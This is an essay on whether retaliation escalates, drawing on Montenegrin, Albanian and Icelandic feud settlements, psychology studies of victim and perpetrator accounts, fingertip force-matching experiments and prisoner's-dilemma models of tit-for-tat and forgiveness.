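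In both regions, people thought it dishonourable to kill in revenge for an accidental death. A mortally wounded man would tell his family how he had been wounded, so that they would know whether it was an accident. These families could ask the victim, whereas the boys in Dodge's experiments had to guess why their puzzles had been wrecked.

### Truces, arbiters and prices

After a killing, the killer's clan stayed indoors for at least a day, because any of them might be shot and going out as usual would have insulted the bereaved. They could not ask for mercy themselves, so chieftains from outside the feud went to the victim's household for them. In Montenegro, the head of that household could make the mediators wait, and they returned until he let them in. An Albanian household head was expected to grant a 24-hour truce at once, during which the killer attended his victim's funeral. The family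 could then extend the truce by 30 days.

Every truce needed a guarantor who was on good terms with both households. He staked his reputation on the truce and had to kill anyone who broke it. In one version of the ceremony, translated by Ergaver, the guarantor warns the victim's family that he can forgive his own blood but not another's.

During the truce, each side chose the same number of arbiters, most often 12 each for a death, and they added up the killings, wounds and damage. One Albanian code set the price of a man's death at six purses of Ottoman silver, and that of a woman's death or a bloody wound at three. Killing someone during a truce cost 22 purses, nearly four times the price of a man's death, and the killer's own community also destroyed the houses of three of his closest relatives. People evidently recognized that some killings went too far.

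What two feuding sides owed each other could cancel out. In 1829, arbiters in the Brčeli tribe ruled that a killing in the feud between the Lorovići and the Aleksići was cancelled by the killing that avenged it, which left only a wound and some damaged property to pay for. The escalation ratio, measured in lives, was 1.

Money was only part of a settlement. In Grbalj, near the Montenegrin coast, Jovo Bojković's father had killed Jovo Zec. In 1890, arbiters ordered Bojković to pay the Zec family more than 160 gold coins and to hold a feast for 300 of their clan. He also had to crawl towards the dead man's son, barefoot and in his underclothes, with his father's rifle hung from his neck. The son ran forward to cut the scene short, handed back the rifle and embraced him. The ceremony gave the victim's side power and the killer's side acceptance, which are what victims and perpetrators need,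 according to Shnabel and Nadler.

### Sixty-five years and two deaths

One of the feuds that Ergaver describes has an itemised bill. In 1577 or 1578 the Paštrovići, a group of clans under Venetian protection on the coast south of Budva, bought land from the Maine, a neighbouring community under Ottoman rule. A year later the two sides were disputing it. Ottoman judges confirmed the Paštrovići's title in 1579 and 1590, and the Sultan's government later ruled in their favour several times, but the dispute turned into a blood feud. In September 1642 a Venetian governor mediated two truces. The parties settled the boundary the following February, and on 24 February 1643 arbiters from both sides dealt with the deaths and injuries.

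They counted in perper, a unit worth half a Venetian ducat. They also ordered the parties to form sworn brotherhoods and godfatherhoods, which turned enemies into a kind of kin.

| Harm | Who was liable | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Killing of the wife of Captain Nikola Ivanov of Ljubotinj | Paštrovići | 600 perper, 4 fraternities, 24 godfatherhoods |
| Killing of Stiepo Lučin of Paštrovići | Montenegrins | 900 perper, 4 fraternities, 24 godfatherhoods |
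| Wounds of Vukac Davidović of Paštrovići | Montenegrins | 150 perper |
| Wounds of Maško Ivan Andrijin and of Ramandan Kusovac, a Turk | Set against each other | No money, 2 fraternities, 2 godfatherhoods |
| Quarrel between Andrija Zanović of Paštrovići and Dragoja Mirčetov of Ljubotinj | Neither | 1 fraternity, 2 godfatherhoods |

After some 65 years, each side claimed for one death. The families may have already settled or stopped pursuing claims for other deaths, but a spiral of retaliation would not be expected to leave equal claims.

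The two killings were not equal in money. Ergaver gives no dates for them and does not say which came first. If the Montenegrins killed Lučin to avenge the captain's wife, they answered a harm valued at 600 with one valued at 900, an escalation ratio of 1.5. If the Paštrovići killed her to avenge him, the ratio was two thirds. The second killing could therefore be an escalation or a de-escalation in money, or an exact match if only lives are counted.

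It's also unclear why the prices differed. The captain's wife may have cost less because she was a woman, since the Albanian code valued a woman's life at half a man's. But in 1585, when some Paštrovići fatally beat a Maine man outside the gates of Budva, an assembly set his price at 600 perper too. Killing a woman was against the rules, yet the arbiters did not charge extra for it. The arbiters and commissioners were entitled to a third of the payments, so they gained from setting them high.

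### Iceland and the Mediterranean

Medieval Iceland had laws and courts but no government to enforce their judgments. Miller (1990), in *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking*, argues that Icelanders feuded according to related norms of honour, reciprocity and balance. First Things' *Art of the Feud* quotes his list of the features that distinguish feuds from wars, duels and simple revenge killings. The two groups take turns attacking and keep score. They gather fighters only occasionally, for limited purposes, and a single clash rarely kills ten or more people. Most feuding peoples also recognise a rough equivalence between an injury and the response to it. In Iceland, the threat of revenge also helped enforce court judgments and settlements.

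In *Cohesive Force*, Jacob Black-Michaud, an anthropologist who compared feuds around the Mediterranean and in the Middle East, treated a feud as a lasting relationship between groups, which a peace agreement suspends but does not end. Boehm, by contrast, described Montenegrins as trying to even the score and stop. Both men could accept that the killings did not escalate, but they disagreed about whether a feud ever ends.

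In 1955, Max Gluckman proposed an older theory of why the violence would stay limited without anyone planning it. He argued that custom divides people in some relationships but ties them together in others. A man whose clan is feuding with the next village may have a sister married there or share a pasture with it, so he wants the quarrel to end. Muir complains that historians relied on this theory for too long, and he cites another historian's criticism that it "sanitized" the feud by making it look like a rational expression of social rules.

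### Why an even feud can last for generations

A feud can outlive the people who started it even if it never escalates, because collective liability passes it on to their relatives. If the killer flees or dies of natural causes, his brother is still liable, and if the victim had no son, a cousin can take revenge.

Heirs need reminding, however, and in these societies other people reminded them. Novik (2026), in *O mesti i smerti*, writes that Albanian men did the killing, but usually a mother, wife or sister urged them to it. A 1955 newspaper report, *Blood Feuds in Montenegro*, describes relatives showing a man his dead brother's bloodstains and telling him that they demanded justice. If a family would not vow revenge, the community despised it and no man would marry its daughters. In *Choosing the Avenger*, a study of feuds in medieval Iceland and England, Miller compares the Icelandic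 woman Þorgerð with the ghost of Hamlet's father, because each has to make a living person act on behalf of a corpse.

The perpetrators Baumeister describes want to leave the past behind. In a feud, a killer's relatives could not safely do so, because the other side could shoot any of their men.

The two sides may also disagree about when the count began. Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. The victim's relatives kill a man from the first clan in return and think the two sides are even. But if the first clan maintains that the first death was an accident, then in its view it never owed a life, the second death was a murder, and it has to take revenge. A third man dies because the clans disagree about whether the first death was an accident, even though both follow the rule of one life for one life.

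In another of Ergaver's cases, the Njeguši clan and the village of Špiljari had been in dispute over land since the sixteenth century. In the early 1600s, after people had died in the fighting, the Sultan's government repeatedly ordered the Njeguši to leave the land alone. Ergaver thinks they ignored the orders because nobody had offered anything for their dead. The two sides made peace in 1620, when the clan's claims for deaths and wounds were set against the damage it had done in raids. The Njeguši were evidently prepared to count stolen crops against dead relatives, which would have been hard to predict from either side's feelings about the harm.

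### Going too far on purpose

Some people did answer a small wrong with a much larger one, and the best-documented of them seem to have done so deliberately. In sixteenth-century Friuli, in north-eastern Italy, the brothers Soldoniero and Federico di Strassoldo sued their cousin Zuan Iosefo for taking more than his share of the income from family property. On 4 October 1561, Zuan Iosefo and three hired men waited for Federico in a ditch that marked the border between Venetian territory and an enclave of the Holy Roman Empire. They shot him as he rode past, killed him with blows to the head and dragged his body to the imperial side to keep the case out of the Venetian courts. Then they escaped into Venetian territory, where the imperial authorities could not arrest them without causing a diplomatic incident.

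This was an enormous overreaction to a lawsuit, but he had planned around two jurisdictions, so misjudging how hard he was hitting back can't alone explain it. Muir finds this sort of calculation throughout the history of feuding. People decided when and how to retaliate, often after long delays, and went to court when they thought it would get them the result they wanted.

Revenge out of proportion to the offence can also have a purpose. The blog Broadstreet points out that it invites counter-revenge, which can quickly grow into large-scale violence when whole kin groups are involved. The prospect of this discourages people from committing the first offence. On this view, people may escalate, and may even have a reputation for it, but they don't usually do so by mistake.

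### How far to trust the rules

Most of what we know about these rules comes from people describing how a feud ought to go. By the time Boehm arrived, Montenegrin rulers and governments had been trying to end blood revenge for more than a century. In *Blood Revenge in Montenegro and the Code of Danilo, Prince of Montenegro*, Doderović and Aleksić reject the claim that Prince Danilo ended it in the 1850s, but they describe what survived as serious traces, not the classic form. Older Montenegrins were therefore probably telling Boehm about their grandparents' world, and people may remember their grandparents as more principled than they really were.

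The written codes have the same weakness. Priests collected much of the Albanian Kanun from oral tradition, and Icelanders wrote their law down in the twelfth century from what people remembered, as Perrin notes in *Of Grey Geese and Burning Lawyers*. Muir warns that the Kanun is expressed as eternal law and that we can learn nothing from it about practice, which was often accidental and changeable. The exemptions may not hold either. Exit News writes that Albanian women and children, historically safe from feuds, have reportedly faced the same threats as men in the past twenty years. It adds that sources disagree on how many families are in danger, and that some accuse others of inflating the figures for gain.

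Ergaver's cases are also biased because they come largely from peace treaties. A settled feud left a document with a notary or a priest, while one that went on until a family moved away or had no men left might leave no record. Her evidence would therefore make feuds look orderly even if half of them weren't.

The stories people like to tell are biased the other way. Muir thinks that feuds survived in memory as cautionary tales, told to children or turned into plays and novels, and quarrels that were settled peacefully rarely make such stories. His own examples include the killing of a duke of Florence, whose assassin was later murdered with the involvement of the Emperor Charles V. The sociologist Roger Gould went through court records in Corsica, an island famous for its vendettas, and found that revenge was rare. To find out whether feuds usually stay level, researchers need dated counts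 of many killings rather than a better collection of cases.

### When one death is worth more than another

Even a feud that follows every rule leaves room for the magnitude gap, because one life for one life fixes only the number of deaths, and the avenger chooses whom to kill. In Montenegro, relatives of a dead criminal were not supposed to seek revenge, but some killed military leaders and other prominent men. If an avenger kills a chieftain to avenge a thief, the count is one for one, but the chieftain's clan is unlikely to consider the two deaths equal.

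Arbiters' prices show that communities did not value all deaths equally either. In Herzegovina, a man's death cost his killer's clan between 100 and 300 silver talers. It could cost more if he left small children, and up to 600 if his clan was large and strong. The increase for children reflects a greater loss, but the increase for a strong clan looks more like the price of avoiding a dangerous enemy. A weak clan that received 100 talers for a similar death had reason to feel cheated.

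The Icelanders in Miller's *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* had a similar difficulty, which his publisher sums up as "one could not get even without going one better". If so, the rules themselves push the escalation ratio above 1, for reasons of honour and without any need for perceptual error. The two causes could be hard to tell apart in practice, because a man who takes a little extra for honour's sake and a man who overestimates his loss both take more than they lost.

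Counting in lives does suppress small errors, though. The pairs who pushed on each other's fingers could add a fraction of a newton at each turn, but a clan can only take whole lives. A clan that felt the loss of one life as 10% greater than it was would still take one life in return. Two lives would be the closer match only if it felt the loss as more than 50% greater. The rule should therefore hold when the gap is modest and fail suddenly when it is large, with the next reply twice the size of the last.

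The count also needs someone to enforce it. Boehm (2011), in *Retaliatory Violence in Human Prehistory*, argues that early human bands had no strong peacemakers to step in after a killing, so lethal retaliation went unchecked. Montenegrin chieftains could step in, but they did not always insist on an accurate count. When a killer's family paid its debt in pistols and knives, the weapons were usually valued at more than they were worth. Sometimes the victim's family then gave the payment back.

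## Whose account is distorted, the victim's or the perpetrator's?

The arbiters who settled Montenegrin feuds priced the same wounds for both sides. Psychologists studying the magnitude gap, however, have more often compared a victim's account of one quarrel with a perpetrator's account of a different one. That comparison can't show whether either account is distorted, or which one.

### The choice of event

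The problem goes back to *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* and affects most of the research that copied its method. Suppose people rate harms from 1 to 10, and the average is 7 for harms they remember suffering and 5 for harms they remember doing. Let *A* be the average rating that the suffered harms deserve and *B* the average that the inflicted ones deserve. Let *m* be the amount victims add and *s* the amount perpetrators subtract. Then:

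gap = (*A* − *B*) + *m* + *s*

A recall study measures only the total gap, which is 2 here, and all of it could come from *A* − *B*. If both parties rate the same event, *A* − *B* is zero and any remaining gap is due to their roles. Separating *m* from *s* also requires an outside standard for how the event should be rated.

Some evidence suggests that people remember worse harms as victims than as perpetrators, which would make *A* larger than *B*. *Morality across time* describes research by Berntsen and colleagues in which people's moral memories were mostly of their own good deeds, such as returning a lost wallet. Helion and colleagues (2020) compared people's memories of wrongs they had committed with their memories of wrongs they had suffered. According to Peters, participants recalled more wrongs as victims, in more sensory detail, and judged them more negatively. Someone with many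 vivid injuries and few vivid offences to choose from will probably tell a worse story about an injury than about an offence.

The choice of event could also hide part of the gap. Peters cites a survey by Krahé and Berger (2013) of 2,149 university students, in which 35.9% of women reported having been victims and 7.6% reported having been perpetrators. Among men, the figures were 19.5% and 13.2%. The rates need not match, since one person can harm several others, but Peters suspects that many perpetrators don't know they did anything wrong. Those people can't describe such an event to a researcher, although they disagree with the victim as much as anyone could.

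One partial remedy is to check that the two sets of stories describe similar offences. Kearns and Fincham (2005) had 117 young adults write one story in each role, and the types of offence did not differ between the two sets. Perpetrators still included more details that softened the offence, and victims included more that made it sound severe. Wainryb and colleagues also found similar kinds of harm in children's two sets of stories. Matching by type is a coarse control, though, because it puts a lie about liking a present in the same category as a lie about an affair. Researchers also cannot tell from these stories whether a victim exaggerated, because there is no record of the event.

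### One story, two readers

Stillwell and Baumeister avoided both difficulties by giving every participant the same written story. Some identified with the victim, some identified with the perpetrator, and a control group took neither role. All of them then retold the story in their own words, so the researchers could compare each retelling with the original.

Victims and perpetrators distorted the story to about the same extent, and both distorted it significantly more than the control group did, mainly by leaving out facts that didn't suit them. Perpetrators omitted facts that made the offence look serious or made them look responsible, and they embellished the mitigating circumstances and their own kind acts. Victims concentrated on details that showed how severe the offence was and played down the good things the perpetrator had done.

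In the second study, 30 people retold the story three to five days later, and the same pattern appeared. In the third, with 87 people, the researchers asked some participants to be as accurate as possible. Victims and perpetrators still distorted the story about equally, and more than the control group, so they were probably not slanting it just because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

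This is the best evidence that both accounts are distorted, but "about the same extent" describes how much people changed the story, and those changes may not have altered the apparent size of the harm equally. The first study also had only 50 people in three groups, too few to detect a modest difference between the roles.

In McCarthy, Rivers and colleagues (2022), *Is the victim-perpetrator asymmetry stronger in situations where blame is being assigned?*, some participants read a description of an aggressive act from one party's position, and others recalled a harm they had done or suffered. Among those who recalled a harm, victims reported more harm and more intent to harm than perpetrators did. Among those who read the same description, Peters reports, victims still saw more intent than perpetrators did, but their ratings of harm did not differ. The paper had 1,371 participants, so a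 small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of difference.

This result would follow if choosing different events produced the gap in harm. It would also follow if imagining a harm is too weak an experience to produce the gap that real harm does. Peters favours the second explanation, and studies using imagined harm have had mixed results. In another study by McCarthy's group, 552 people considered a scenario in which a colleague breaks a mug, and victims did rate the act as worse than perpetrators did.

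If the gap between victims' and perpetrators' accounts comes from people protecting themselves, it should widen when blame is at stake, and McCarthy and colleagues expected it to. In the same experiments, they told half of their participants that the aim was to determine who was more to blame, but this did not change the gap in either study. This result is evidence against self-protection as the cause.

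Peters gives two more reasons for doubt. After apartheid, South African perpetrators who could win their freedom by telling everything they knew still could not recall much that their victims remembered in detail. Some may have been feigning, but others may never have stored the details, because the violence was routine for them. In an experiment by Helion and colleagues, perpetrators found justified wrongs no easier to recall than unjustified ones, though unjustified wrongs should be more threatening to remember.

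On the perpetrator's side, Dolan (2020), in *Selfish people misremember their actions*, reports research in which people who had behaved selfishly recalled being more generous than they were. Their behaviour was recorded, so the error was clearly in their memory. The research can't show whether the people they short-changed misremembered too.

### Perpetrators who judge themselves harshly

*Do You Feel the Same?* (Frisch, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered experiments with 950 people in total. The researchers randomly assigned each person to imagine being the perpetrator, the victim or, in two of the experiments, a bystander. Everyone judged one version of an event in which nobody was hurt and another in which somebody was. They rated how wrong, impermissible and blameworthy the act was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 5.

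In the first experiment, one student welds a piece of metal that another is holding. The victims judged the act more harshly (3.80) than the perpetrators (3.38). Most of the difference came from the version in which the victim's hand was burned, because the injury made the victims' judgments harsher but hardly affected the perpetrators'.

In the other two experiments, a woman looking after a friend's two-year-old leaves him beside a full bath while she answers the phone. When she returns, he is either still standing there or has drowned. In the second experiment, participants who imagined being the woman judged her about as harshly as those who imagined being the child's mother (4.56 and 4.58). In the third, they judged her slightly more harshly than the mother group did when the child drowned (4.85 against 4.68).

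Scores so close to the maximum leave victims little room to be harsher than perpetrators. But in the third experiment, perpetrators were also a little harsher than victims when the child was unhurt (4.33 against 4.18), where victims had more room to be harsher. Bystanders in the second experiment gave a milder average (4.26) than either party, so compared with them, the perpetrators exaggerated their guilt.

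In all three experiments, however, victims were more interested than perpetrators in being assertive and in control when they next dealt with the other person, and perpetrators were more interested in being caring and close. Victims and perpetrators could therefore want very different things after a harm even when they agreed on how blameworthy it was.

Frisch and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently when they imagine a role than when they are in it. They cite a study in which people who acted and people who watched differed in a real economic game, but not when other participants only imagined the roles.

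### Two people and one real incident

Mikula and colleagues (1998) had both parties judge the same real event. In their first study, each partner in 51 couples described one occasion when the other had treated them unjustly and one when they had treated the other unjustly. Both partners then answered questions about every incident. The researchers repeated this with 44 pairs of friends, and then with 40 couples who wrote their incidents down to give a fuller account.

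In all three studies, victims considered the treatment more unjust than perpetrators did and attributed more intent and responsibility to the perpetrator. Perpetrators considered the treatment more justified. The choice of event can't explain these differences, because both people judged the same events. Victims who were happier in the relationship saw less injustice and less intent, so the gap was smaller in good relationships.

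Adams and Inesi (2016) created a small but real harm in the laboratory. One participant could choose a pleasant activity, which left another to complete an unpleasant survey. Victims thought the harm was more intentional than perpetrators did, though only 32 people took part.

Neither study shows that victims think a harm is *larger*, because injustice and intent are different from size. Feeney and Hill (2006) came closer to testing this by having 107 couples fill in diaries and questionnaires about recent events, including one in which each partner had hurt the other. On most questions both partners favoured themselves, as usual. But perpetrators thought they had damaged their partner's well-being more than the partner said they had, which is the reverse of the magnitude gap. Peters suggests that couples see more of the consequences of what they do to each other than other people do.

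Something similar happens when victim and offender agree that an act was unfair. Gosse (2011) studied such events in *Role Differences in the Perception of Injustice*. In an experiment with invented scenarios, offenders proposed punishment more often than victims or neutral observers did, and victims were more willing than the others to settle for minimal compensation. Romantic couples showed the same mutual accommodation, and in a third study, covering more kinds of relationship, people were more accommodating the better the relationship was.

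Simply Psychology's *Betrayers usually accept personal responsibility for their actions* likewise reports that people who had betrayed someone close to them overwhelmingly accepted responsibility instead of blaming the victim. These studies may leave out the worst cases, because couples about to separate are unlikely to volunteer for research and enemies seldom agree that an act was unfair. The evidence against a gap in harm therefore comes mostly from people who still care about each other.

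### What an outsider can settle

To measure how much victims magnify harm and how much perpetrators minimise it, researchers need a judge who is neither. Witnesses and independent raters have given opposite answers. When 408 adults recalled harms they had done, suffered and witnessed, they rated the harms they had witnessed, like those they had suffered, as more severe than those they had done, which suggests that the perpetrators' accounts are the distorted ones. But when independent raters read the accounts by Elshout's avengers, they rated the original offences 2.60 points lower than the avengers had, and the avengers' revenge only 0.52 points higher. By the raters' standard, the avengers magnified the offences against them five times as much as they minimised their revenge.

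The raters' figures depend on how strangers respond to a written paragraph. If reading about a harm makes it seem a point milder than it was, whoever did it, correcting for that would reduce the victims' magnifying to 1.60 and raise the perpetrators' minimising to 1.52, making them nearly equal. The total stays at 3.12 whatever the correction, but the split between victim and perpetrator depends entirely on how accurately the outsiders judge harm.

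Outsiders also tend to favor victims. In Camara (2025), *When empathy leads to aggression*, observers' average concern was 67 for the victim of a deliberate harm and 11 for the perpetrator. Even when the harm was accidental, the averages were 43 and 25. In *Virtuous victims*, people judged victims of wrongdoing, but not victims of accidents, to be more moral than others. If a witness takes the victim's side, their agreement with the victim's rating is not an independent check on it.

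Some outsiders favor the perpetrator instead. Dawtry, in *Rape myth acceptance, victim blame and memory reconstruction*, found that people who believed more myths about rape remembered a rape scenario in ways that fitted those beliefs, and blamed the victim more. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Selectively Remember the Details of Atrocities That Absolve In-Group Members* describes an experiment in which participants heard why soldiers had committed atrocities, then heard the stories again without some of the reasons. They tended to forget the missing reasons if the soldiers were Afghan, but not if the soldiers were American like them.

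Even the wording of a question affects how people compare harms. In *Reluctance to Downplay*, people compared two crimes of the same type, one with a single victim and one with three. When asked which crime deserved more punishment, 27.2% gave both the same, but 39.5% did so when asked which deserved less, apparently because they disliked treating any serious harm as the lesser one.

An outsider with a record of events can still establish whether Ana apologised, how many times she had taken Tom's things, and which of these facts each of them left out. He can't say how much Tom should miss a present from his sister, and that feeling can change. *Scientists shed light on how forgiveness does and doesn’t reshape memories* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people who had forgiven a wrong remembered its details no less clearly but felt differently about it. In an experiment by Wu (2026), participants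 rated unpleasant pictures that someone had chosen for them as less unpleasant after forgiving that person, and still did so the next day. That person had also apologised, so the apology may have contributed to the change.

### Which part of the gap is left

When victims and perpetrators judge the same event, they still reliably differ on how deliberate and how unjust it was, whether they are couples, friends or strangers in a laboratory. The gap in how much harm they think was done is much less consistent. It is clear in recall studies, appears only sometimes when people imagine a role, and was reversed among Feeney and Hill's couples. A good part of the harm gap in recall studies may come from which events people chose to recall, but the studies use too many different scales to express that share as a percentage.

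Victims and perpetrators both distort the stories they tell by leaving out what doesn't suit them. When they rate harm, there is no good evidence that either role generally misjudges its size. Tom is the better judge of how much he minds about the mug, and Ana is the better judge of why it broke, although Frisch and colleagues point out that people can be mistaken even about their own intentions. If Ana and Tom are like the people in these experiments, they could come to agree on what the loss meant to him and still disagree about whether she had been careless.

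## When does unequal matching grow into a spiral?

Even a small gap between the harm victims feel and the harm perpetrators think they did could cause great damage if it compounded from one retaliation to the next. Whether it compounds depends on how much harm people return for a given amount received.

### The same ratio every time

Suppose a victim counts a harm at *v* times its real size and a perpetrator counts it at *p* times its real size. Tom suffers a harm of size *x*, which feels to him like *v* × *x*. He wants to do something back that will seem just as large to him. A reply of size *y* will seem to him like *p* × *y*, so he needs *p* × *y* = *v* × *x*, and therefore

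*y* = (*v*/*p*) × *x*

An honest matcher's escalation ratio is *v*/*p*. If Ana has the same biases, she multiplies the harm by the same ratio, and after *n* replies it is (*v*/*p*)ⁿ times its original size. At a ratio of 1.1, the harm doubles in a little over seven replies and reaches about 2.6 times its original size after ten. At 1.38, it doubles in just over two.

Whether retaliation escalates depends only on the ratio of how heavily people count the harm they suffer to how heavily they count the harm they do. Victims who add 10% produce about the same growth as perpetrators who count only 91% of what they do, so predicting a spiral doesn't require knowing whose account is distorted. Someone who exaggerates both kinds of harm equally will match perfectly. If the two sides have different ratios, harm grows when the product of the ratios is above 1. If Tom always returned 20% more than he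 received and Ana always returned 20% less, the harm would shrink by 4% with each pair of replies (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96).

The fingertip experiment by Shergill and colleagues seems to fit this model well. A push of 0.25 N that grows by 38% a turn reaches about 3.3 N after eight turns (0.25 × 1.38⁸), close to the 3.45 N implied by the measured average rise of 3.2 N. But this agreement is weak evidence that the ratio stayed constant, because the 38% is itself an average over the same turns. Pairs who added 0.4 N every turn would also have gained 3.2 N in eight turns.

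### A fixed amount plus a share

People may also respond differently to small harms and large ones. Suppose that they return

*y* = *a* + *b* × *x*

where *a* is an amount they add whatever happened to them and *b* is the share of the received harm that they return on top of it. A person might have a positive *a* because he thinks a reply is pointless unless the other person notices it.

If *b* is below 1, there is a size at which the reply equals the harm it answers. Setting *x* = *a* + *b* × *x* gives *x* = *a*/(1 − *b*), which is 2.5 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.6. Each reply multiplies the distance from this level by *b*, so in this example the distance shrinks by 40% each time, whether the harms start above or below 2.5.

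| Reply | After a first harm of 0.5 | After a first harm of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 5.20 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 4.12 |
| 4 | 2.24 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 2.34 | 3.08 |

The first reply to the small harm has an escalation ratio of 2.6, far above that of the fingertip pairs, yet the harm in that quarrel never exceeds 2.5. The ratio at any step is *b* + *a*/*x*, so it falls as the harm grows. The same people would therefore appear to escalate steeply in a study of only mild provocations and to calm down in a study of only severe ones. In either study, a single reply would not be enough to tell where the quarrel was heading.

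If *b* is 1, the harm grows by *a* at every reply and never settles, as when an avenger takes exactly what he lost and a little more for honour. If *b* is above 1, the harm grows by a larger amount at each reply.

When the two people have different values of *a* and *b*, both of their responses determine whether the exchange settles. Suppose Ana does Tom a harm of *x*. He returns *a*₁ + *b*₁ × *x*, and she answers with *a*₂ + *b*₂ × (*a*₁ + *b*₁ × *x*). The part of her response that depends on the original harm is *b*₁ × *b*₂ × *x*, so the exchange settles whenever *b*₁ × *b*₂ is below 1. One of them can therefore have a *b* above 1 without causing a spiral, if the other's is low enough.

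The quarrel may still settle at an unpleasant level. If *a* is 1 for both, Tom's *b* is 1.2 and Ana's is 0.7, the product of their *b* values is 0.84, and the quarrel stops growing only when Tom's harms reach 13.75 and Ana's reach about 10.6. Two people with a *b* of 0.6 would settle at 2.5, several times lower. Tom also does more harm than he receives for as long as the quarrel continues.

### Pairs who settled on a force

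Takagi and colleagues found this settling pattern in fingertip presses. They first tested eight people alone. A robot pressed on each person's right index finger for five seconds, and after a short rest the person pressed back on the locked lever with the same finger, trying to match the force. Each person did this 30 times, with forces from 0.5 to 10 N and no feedback. On average they overshot forces below 2 N and undershot those above it, as expected with a positive *a* and a *b* below 1.

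Drift in people's memory of a push could produce the same pattern, but memory alone should have put the crossover near the middle of the range, at about 5 N. It was at 2 N, so these people probably also had some tendency to press too softly.

The team then recruited 16 same-sex pairs of strangers, who sat side by side with a curtain between them and knew they were exchanging forces with a partner. The robot started each of 15 trials by pressing one of them with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 N, and the pair then passed the force back and forth six times. The forces converged close to the level predicted from the results of people tested alone. In one typical pair, they converged to between 2 and 3 N.

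Based on this evidence, Takagi and colleagues object to using the 2003 two-finger task, in which a person feels the force in both fingers, to predict what pairs will do. Taken at face value, its results imply that force will escalate indefinitely. When they and another laboratory compared it with a one-finger task, people using one finger overshot small forces and undershot large ones.

The dispute is about whether *b* in the formula is above or below 1. In Valè and colleagues' reanalysis, *b* was above 1 for most groups who pressed on their own fingers. But in the healthy comparison group for the patients with schizophrenia, they found clear evidence only of a fixed extra amount, so even the two-finger task doesn't always give a *b* above 1.

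The two experiments with pairs also started at very different forces. The 2003 pairs began at 0.25 N, far below the 2 N crossover, where both formulas predict growth. Takagi's pairs began at 2 N or more, where their own formula predicts that the force will fall or stay about level. Neither team tested pairs across the whole range, so the results may not conflict. Takagi and colleagues point out that the 2003 pairs escalated to a force similar to the one their own pairs converged on.

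A line with *a* = 0.9 N and *b* = 0.75 would also take a push of 0.25 N to about 3.3 N in eight turns, the same as 38% growth. After 16 turns, however, constant growth would have reached 43 N, roughly the weight of four kilograms, while the line would have levelled off just below 3.6 N. Eight more turns in the 2003 experiment could have shown which pattern fits better.

Takagi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 pairs who sat facing each other. Twenty-two of the 30 people pressed much more softly than their partner had, so the force they exchanged fell quickly. The other eight behaved like the people behind the curtain. Both partners in a pair were always in the same group, and the team conclude that when one partner pressed too softly, the other began to do so too.

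It is safer to conclude that 11 of 15 pairs de-escalated than that 22 people changed how they pressed. The team sorted people by the average forces they gave and received, and those averages are linked within a pair. If one partner returned half of every push and the other matched every push exactly, the force would halve with every two replies, and both would end up with low averages.

People pushed with less force when they faced their partner. Takagi and colleagues suggest that the partner's gaze, discomfort at sitting so close to a stranger, or the sight of the partner's reactions may have been responsible. They couldn't tell whether people felt the push as lighter or felt it correctly and chose to return less. If people chose to return less, restraint towards someone they could see was enough to outweigh any sensory error, at least between strangers who had no quarrel and several seconds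 to rest between pushes.

### When the only choice is whether to retaliate

Many people can choose only whether to retaliate, not how strongly. Game theorists study this kind of choice with the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, but players who meet repeatedly do better if both cooperate.

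The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of this game in the late 1970s. Tit-for-tat won both, but no moves were misread in them. Suppose Ana and Tom both play tit-for-tat and have cooperated for two rounds. In round 3, Ana cooperates again, but Tom mistakes her move for a defection.

| Round | Ana | Tom | Ana's points | Tom's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates, but misreads Ana | 3 | 3 |
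| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |

In round 4, Tom punishes a defection that never happened, while Ana copies his cooperation from round 3. In round 5, she punishes his real defection, and he copies her cooperation from round 4. They keep taking turns punishing each other, and their average score falls from 3 points a round to 2.5. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, presents this vulnerability to misreading as a weakness of tit-for-tat.

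With its escalation ratio of 1, tit-for-tat passes on the error undiminished.

Another mistake can end the alternation or make it worse. In each round, one side is due to defect and the other to cooperate. If the side due to defect misreads the other's last move and cooperates, both go back to cooperating. If the side due to cooperate misreads and defects, both defect until another mistake returns them to taking turns.

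If mistakes are equally likely in both directions, the pair will spend a quarter of the time cooperating, half taking turns defecting, and a quarter both defecting. Their long-run average is ¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 points, a quarter less than they would get from steady cooperation. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, the mathematician Karl Sigmund commented that a player who chose at random would do just as well.

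The long-run figure doesn't depend on how rare the mistakes are. A lower error rate makes peace last longer, but it also makes each feud last longer, because only another mistake can end it. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low error rates. People who deal with each other only a few times may still finish before the first mistake.

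The 2.25 average is also too high if people tend to see hostility. If Ana and Tom misread cooperation as defection three times as often as the reverse, the same calculation gives an average of about 1.7 points a round. If they make only the hostile mistake, they eventually both defect and never return to cooperation, so each gets 1 point a round from then on.

### Forgiving one defection in three

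One remedy is to let some defections go unanswered. A player of generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but after a defection he still cooperates with probability *q*. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, gives the formula that Sigmund and Martin Nowak published in 1992 for the best value of *q*:

*q* = min[1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)]

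*T* is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5), *R* for mutual cooperation (3), *P* for mutual defection (1) and *S* for cooperating with a defector (0). The two expressions equal 1/3 and 1/2, and the answer is the smaller value, 1/3.

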